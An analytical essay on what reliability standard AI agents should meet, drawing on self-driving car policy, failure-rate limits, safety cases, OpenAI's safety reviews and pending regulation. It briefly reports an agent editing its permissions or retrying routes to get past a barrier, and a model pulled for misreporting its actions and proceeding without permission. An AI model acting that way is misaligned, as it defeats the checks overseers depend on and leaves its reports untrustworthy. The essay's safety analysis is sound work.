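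### No worse than the average person

The main argument for this standard is that waiting for a better machine could lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars onto US roads when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios of how the cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

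This result depends on the early cars getting better. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* notes that about 35,000 people a year died on US roads at the time. Suppose self-driving cars took over half the driving. Cars that were 10% safer would save 1,750 lives a year, so a ten-year wait for better ones would lead to 17,500 more deaths. But cars that were 90% safer would save 15,750 lives a year. If the early cars never improved, a country that waited would catch up in total lives saved within 15 months of letting the better cars onto its roads. Kalra and Groves concluded that waiting would lead to more deaths because in their model the early cars also improve, and experience on the road speeds this up.

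The argument is weaker for most AI agents. A company can learn much of what it needs to know about a refund agent from a small trial, and delaying the full launch wastes customers' time but doesn't endanger their lives.

Critics can also object that an average doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose human drivers kill 60 people in cars and 40 on foot each year, and automated cars would kill 30 and 50. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but deaths on foot would rise by a quarter. Unlike the passengers, the pedestrians did not choose to use these cars. They never agreed to human drivers either, but the change would put them at greater risk for other people's benefit, which needs a better justification than fewer deaths overall.

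Accountability is a separate problem. A court can punish a drunk driver but not software, and a system's good average performance doesn't determine who must compensate a victim. Lawmakers can address this by making a company legally responsible. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

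### As good as a careful and competent person

Britain has chosen a stricter standard than the average driver. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the cars than without them. Careful and competent driving is already the legal standard for people, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

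In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation, the Department for Transport proposes to apply the standard by judging the cars much as an examiner judges a learner, on how they control the vehicle, anticipate hazards, obey the rules, treat other road users and adapt to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

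The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The figures would also arrive only after ministers had authorised the car. The department rejected a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one, and a higher standard would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low, and others doubted that the cars could meet it.

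Behavioural tests are weaker evidence for AI systems because they were designed for people. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can infer a good deal about how that person will drive elsewhere. The inference is less safe for a learned system, which may drive well throughout the test and still drive past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did after an update.

The Act's remedy is continuing supervision. A company of good repute and good financial standing must take general responsibility for keeping each authorised car up to standard. Ministers may suspend an authorisation while they investigate even a single suspected traffic offence. One authorisation can cover every car of a type, so a suspension can apply to all of them at once. Fleets can't use the scheme yet because this part of the Act had not come into force by June 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance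 brokers' association, expects the safety principles to reach Parliament in 2027.

Other occupations have standards of care too. A careful bookkeeper, for example, phones a supplier to confirm new bank details before paying. But such standards don't account for volume, and an AI agent may make far more payments than a bookkeeper does.

### A maximum failure rate for each degree of harm

Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft computer may fail according to what a failure would do, not how often a person would fail at the same job. IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronics that keep industrial plants safe, likewise ties the permitted probability of failure to the consequences, and Princeton University recommends it as a model for AI agents. This approach gives engineers a target before they start, and poor human performance can't lower it.

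Rabanser and colleagues suggest a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents acting alone. That range would probably also apply in critical infrastructure, according to Princeton University. No agent came close to it in March 2026. Lower reliability may be enough where a person reviews the work before it takes effect.

Even the top of that range leaves 100 failures a day in a system that takes 10 million actions a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures do, so the limit has to take account of both severity and volume. For each kind of failure, the highest acceptable probability per action is

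$$p_{\max} = \frac{\text{tolerable failures per year}}{\text{actions per year}}$$

A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day, 250 days a year, makes 25,000 a year. If her employer can tolerate one serious failure a year, she may fail seriously once in 25,000 decisions. A system that takes 10 million actions a day takes 3.65 billion a year, so the same tolerance allows it one serious failure in 3.65 billion actions, a rate 146,000 times lower than hers.

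By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 11 billion actions without a serious failure, or three years at full volume. A smaller system would need just as long, because it takes fewer actions per year but the failure rate allowed per action is higher by the same factor. If the company can tolerate $F$ failures a year, the test always takes $3/F$ years at full volume.

Few companies would run a system at full volume for three years to find out whether it was reliable enough to deploy. They could use simulated tests instead. With 100,000 copies of the system running in parallel and a minute per test, 11 billion tests would take about 11 weeks, though the result would be only as reliable as the tests and the judge scoring them.

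The time needed varies widely with the harm. The table gives invented examples of the tolerances a company might set for a system that takes 10 million actions a day.

| Failure | Tolerable number | Limit per action | Time without a failure, at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund wrong by less than $50 | 365,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 4 minutes |
| Loss of one customer's records | 365 a year | 1 in 10 million | 3 days |
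| Loss of all customers' records | 1 a century | 1 in 365 billion | 300 years |

Testing can cover the first two kinds of failure. For the loss of all records, the company needs a second barrier. Suppose the agent attempts a mass deletion at most once in 10 million actions, and separate permission software wrongly allows at most 1 such attempt in 36,500. The chance that both happen is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{36{,}500} = \frac{1}{365 \text{ billion}}$$

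The company can check the agent's part in three days and the permission software's part with about 110,000 attempted deletions on a test system. Showing that the agent alone met the target would have taken 300 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the real attempts are no more likely to get through than the test ones. If the agent tries one route after another until something works, or can edit the permissions, the real figure could be far worse than 1 in 36,500. The second barrier should therefore be simple and out of the agent's reach, as in the Simplex architecture. Backups that the agent can't alter or delete would also help, by turning a permanent loss into a few hours' interruption.

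Supporters of parity can fairly argue that the tolerable number of failures, the figure at the top of the formula, should rise with the amount of human work the system replaces, provided the failures are separate and the company can put each one right. If the system does the work of 146,000 clerks, and each clerk would cause one serious failure a year, the employer would already be living with 146,000 failures. Holding the system to one would rule out a machine that causes 1,000. The tolerable number should not rise for failures that would close the company or kill many people, because serving more customers doesn't enable a company to survive more bankruptcies. For those failures, the limit per action has to become stricter in proportion to the volume of actions.

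The other way to avoid the three-year test is to expand a system's use gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. Only OpenAI's account is available, but the company has little reason to invent a gap in its own testing.

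Expanding slowly means that failures happen while few copies are running, but it doesn't prevent them. For an assessor with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of extending a clean record a thousandfold without a mishap at only 1 in 1,000. The company should therefore expect mishaps as it expands, and before it starts, it needs limits that make each one survivable.

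### A safety case that an outsider judges

The permission software, the backups and the slow expansion need to work together, and a single failure rate can't show whether they do. Engineers in some dangerous industries use a safety case to show that their safeguards work together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

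A safety case for a refund agent might claim that no fault can cost the company more than $10,000. This would be true if payment software limits all copies of the agent to a combined $10,000 an hour and staff can stop payments within an hour of a fault appearing. The company could support both claims with tests of the limit and results from unannounced drills, without estimating how often the language model is wrong. An outside assessor might then ask for the results of night drills and find that staff took up to three hours to stop payments. The safety case would fail, and the company would have to lower the limit to about $3,300 an hour or put more people on the night shift.

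A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, such as tests, proofs and operating records, and requires the developer to state the conditions on which safety depends. This makes it suitable for new systems, which have no long operating record.

The danger with a safety case is that the people who write it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had made people more confident without making the aircraft safer. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found the document full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

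AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, but outsiders have had a limited role so far. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complications nobody has seen before.

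To guard against wishful thinking, the proposal requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. The training team must answer it, and senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the training run stops automatically.

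The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI's reviewers do sometimes reject models. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company scrapped the September release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission. This is evidence that an internal check can stop a valuable product, though OpenAI alone set and applied the standard.

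In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that resemble parts of a safety case, such as the claim that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes in the September guidelines.

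### What companies have to do now

None of the main laws and commitments on AI appears to set a numerical limit on how often an agent may fail.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a guarantee. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the law sets no minimum figure. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. Many AI agents used in business will fall outside the high-risk category.

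In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a developer follows its own safety plan, which is different from showing that its agents rarely fail. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of such promises would be enough to endanger the public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports.

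Some of the developers' documents contain numbers, but they measure other things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a threshold for severity, not for probability, and the loss of a small company's database is far below it. OpenAI's newest proposal would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model that does this extremely well could still delete the wrong table.

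Binding rules may follow. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements since September, when its head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these include independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. The same article quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who thinks the proposals are inadequate and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

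Amodei would also keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new rules. Liability gives a company a reason to set its own limits. It works less well for the largest losses, since a company with $10 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Congress had made little progress on any of this by 30 November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may try to pass a bill. For now, a business that gives an agent access to its live systems mostly has to set its own limits.

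### Which parts of the argument hold

The argument for a guarantee started from the premise that people make mistakes, so nobody should demand perfection from machines. None of the four standards requires perfection, and even the aviation limit allows some failures.

When AI agents do open-ended work, their mistakes are harder to foresee than human ones. Their stated confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they will fail, and they sometimes fail at things that people find easy. This is less true of a system that does one narrow job and has a long record, because its operator can learn where it tends to go wrong.

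Whether an AI system takes more actions than a person would depends on how a company uses it. An agent that waits for a person to approve each action works at roughly human speed, but thousands of copies running without required approval plainly take more actions than a person would.

A human-level error rate is enough when errors are small and separate and the AI system is doing work that people would otherwise have done, since the total harm stays the same. It is not enough when failures happen together and overwhelm the people who repair them, when one failure can destroy something irreplaceable, or when the system does a great deal of work that nobody did before.

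The risk of greater harm calls for a guarantee in advance only where monitoring and correction would be too slow. If an agent can lose $10,000 an hour and staff reliably stop it within the hour, a company that can afford to lose $10,000 may simply monitor it. Monitoring is not enough if the agent can delete the only copy of a database, because staff can't undo the deletion. The guarantee a company needs therefore depends on what it is about to let the agent do.

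| Power | Is parity with people enough? | What to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies that a person approves | Usually | How many errors the reviewer catches |
| Paying small refunds alone | Yes, if the work replaces human work | A spending limit across all copies, and a tested way to stop |
| Changing live records | Only if staff can restore them | Backups beyond the agent's reach, and a successful trial restoration |
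| Deleting backups or switching off part of a power grid | No | An independent barrier with a demonstrated failure limit |

This also settles much of the dispute with the three replies, because matching the human error rate is a fair standard for small refunds but a poor one for backups.

A company should try to reduce total harm, including harm from rare disasters, but nobody can estimate the frequency of such disasters from a few good years. If an agent loses $1,000 a day through small errors and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a $100 million loss, its expected harm is $11,000 a day, but a year's accounts will most likely show only the small losses. Anyone who cares about total harm therefore has reason to limit the worst case too. They would still have to decide separately how far some people may bear more risk so that others bear less.

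The objection that guarantees are unattainable is largely correct about how often a language model will err on the open internet, but it doesn't apply to limits on how much harm an error can do. A bank can guarantee that an agent with $500 in its account and no overdraft will not spend $501, whatever the agent's reasons for trying. The objection still holds where the dangerous action is also the useful one, as when an agent negotiates a binding contract or designs a drug. Spending limits and permissions can't distinguish a good contract from a ruinous one, so someone competent has to read it before the company signs.
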